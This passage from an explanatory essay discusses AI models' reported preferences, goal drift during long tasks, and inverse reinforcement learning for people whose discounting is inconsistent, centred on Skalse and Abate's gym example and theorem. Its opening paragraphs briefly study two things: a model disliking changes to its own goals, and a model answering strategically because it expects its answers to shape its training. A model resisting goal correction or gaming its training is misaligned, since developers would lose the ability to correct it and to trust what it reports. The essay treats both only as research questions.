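The result has another explanation. A model that had learned to value human life might rank low any future in which an AI system prefers a kayak to a child's life, whether that system is the model itself or one from a rival company, without caring about its own goals as such. To separate the two explanations, one could ask the model about the same change in a different system. One could also ask about changes to its own goals that its developers or users would welcome, which an agent that protects its goals should still dislike.

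Disliking a change also does not prevent it. In another part of the same study, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Answers to hypothetical questions could also mislead in the other direction if a model behaved strategically because it expected its answers to influence its training.

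Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether preferences drift during long stretches of unrelated work. They placed their questions inside records of software repairs, which contained code, a bug description and a proposed fix, and compared the models' answers with their answers to the questions alone. The rankings given by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed. When the researchers revealed the record in ten stages, the utilities GPT-4o-mini assigned to seven outcomes showed almost no trend.

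This is evidence that a large amount of irrelevant text does not change the preferences these models report. It is weak evidence about whether an agent will keep pursuing a goal, because the models had no goal beyond the repair and nothing in the record gave them a reason to want something else. A harder test would give a model a task lasting many hours, with obstacles and competing requests, and measure what it was working towards at the end.

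### Learning what an inconsistent person wants

In the experiments above, researchers ask questions and record the answers, but an AI system meant to help people may have to infer what they want from what they do. The standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for rewards that would explain the behaviour it observes. The program needs an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour, and most such programs assume that people discount exponentially.

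Under that assumption, a program given data on someone who buys a gym membership and then never goes may infer that they enjoy owning memberships. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman tried to avoid such mistakes in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Their method infers what a person wants together with any hyperbolic discounting or false beliefs.

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) asked how much such a method could learn even with unlimited data and a correct account of how the person discounts. Their example is a gym. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising at the next step, 30 for the benefits one step later, and 0 for going home. If a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1+t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so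 joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better. A naive person joins and never exercises, a sophisticated one doesn't join, and a resolute one joins and exercises.

A second naive person with the same discounting gets 1 from joining, because they like having a membership card, and −1 from exercising, with no benefits afterwards. The following table compares the two people.

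| | Wants to be fit | Likes the card |
|---|---|---|
| Value of joining, seen from the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, seen after joining | −1 | −1 |
| What the person does | joins, goes home | joins, goes home |
| Undiscounted total if they join and go home | −1 | 1 |
| Undiscounted total if they join and exercise | 13 | 0 |

The two people behave identically, so watching them in this situation would never distinguish them. This holds even if they sometimes choose the worse option by mistake, as Skalse and Abate assume, because in that model the chance of a mistake depends only on how the values of the available actions compare. But a helper who wanted each person to have the largest undiscounted total should urge the first to exercise and leave the second alone.

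Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. They consider tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps and in which at least one action affects where the person goes next. Suppose a program observes someone with one discount function and must find the best policy under another, which gives the next step a different weight. Whatever the person's rewards are, some other rewards would produce exactly the same behaviour but call for a different policy under the second function. This holds whether the person is naive, sophisticated or resolute.

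The theorem also applies to two exponential discounters with different rates, so the difficulty does not come only from hyperbolic discounting. With an exponential discounter, the program can avoid the difficulty by keeping the person's own rate. The rewards it infers may still be wrong, but not in ways that change the best policy. With a naive hyperbolic discounter, keeping the person's own way of discounting and planning means reproducing what they already do, including paying for a gym they never use. To do better, the program must evaluate the person's life by some other standard, and the theorem shows that their behaviour may not reveal enough to apply it.

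More varied evidence would help tell the two people apart. The person who wants to be fit might agree to pay a fine for every missed session if someone explained what was likely to happen, while the one who likes the card would have no reason to. A program could also ask them. But it would still have to decide whether to follow the preferences the person had when signing up or the ones they had when they went home, and better data would not settle that. Skalse and Abate note that once preferences change over time, there is no longer a clear sense in which one policy is better than another.

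### From behaviour to what rationality requires

About half of Halevy's students changed their choices, but this does not show that rational agents may do so, just as a wrong answer in arithmetic is not made right by being common. The other half's consistency does not show that rationality requires it either, since they could have been consistent out of habit, or because nothing happened to them in four weeks.

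Behaviour can, however, test the factual premises of arguments about rationality. Omohundro predicted that AI systems would make themselves rational, which might bring them closer to exponential discounting as they improve. Mazeika and colleagues found the opposite trend. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, because Omohundro meant systems that can inspect and rewrite their own code, and because the study tested one-day choices about money by models that are no longer the most capable. But it suggests that more capable models will not necessarily become exponential discounters as a by-product of training.

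Experiments can also reveal whether people who change their choices think they have made a mistake. If most people who saw that their choices conflicted wanted to remove the conflict, that would be some evidence that they accept time consistency as a standard for themselves, as many people accept transitivity when someone points out a cycle in their preferences. Halevy did not show the students their earlier answers, to avoid prompting them to be consistent for its own sake. Janssens and colleagues showed the Nigerian participants their earlier division, and 43.8% changed it anyway. When interviewers asked why, the participants talked about how they would use the money. They don't seem to have felt bound by their earlier choice, although they might have felt differently about a promise.

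The same evidence from a language model would be harder to interpret. A model that revised its choices after being shown that they conflict might be applying its own standard, or it might be repeating what economists have written about time consistency.
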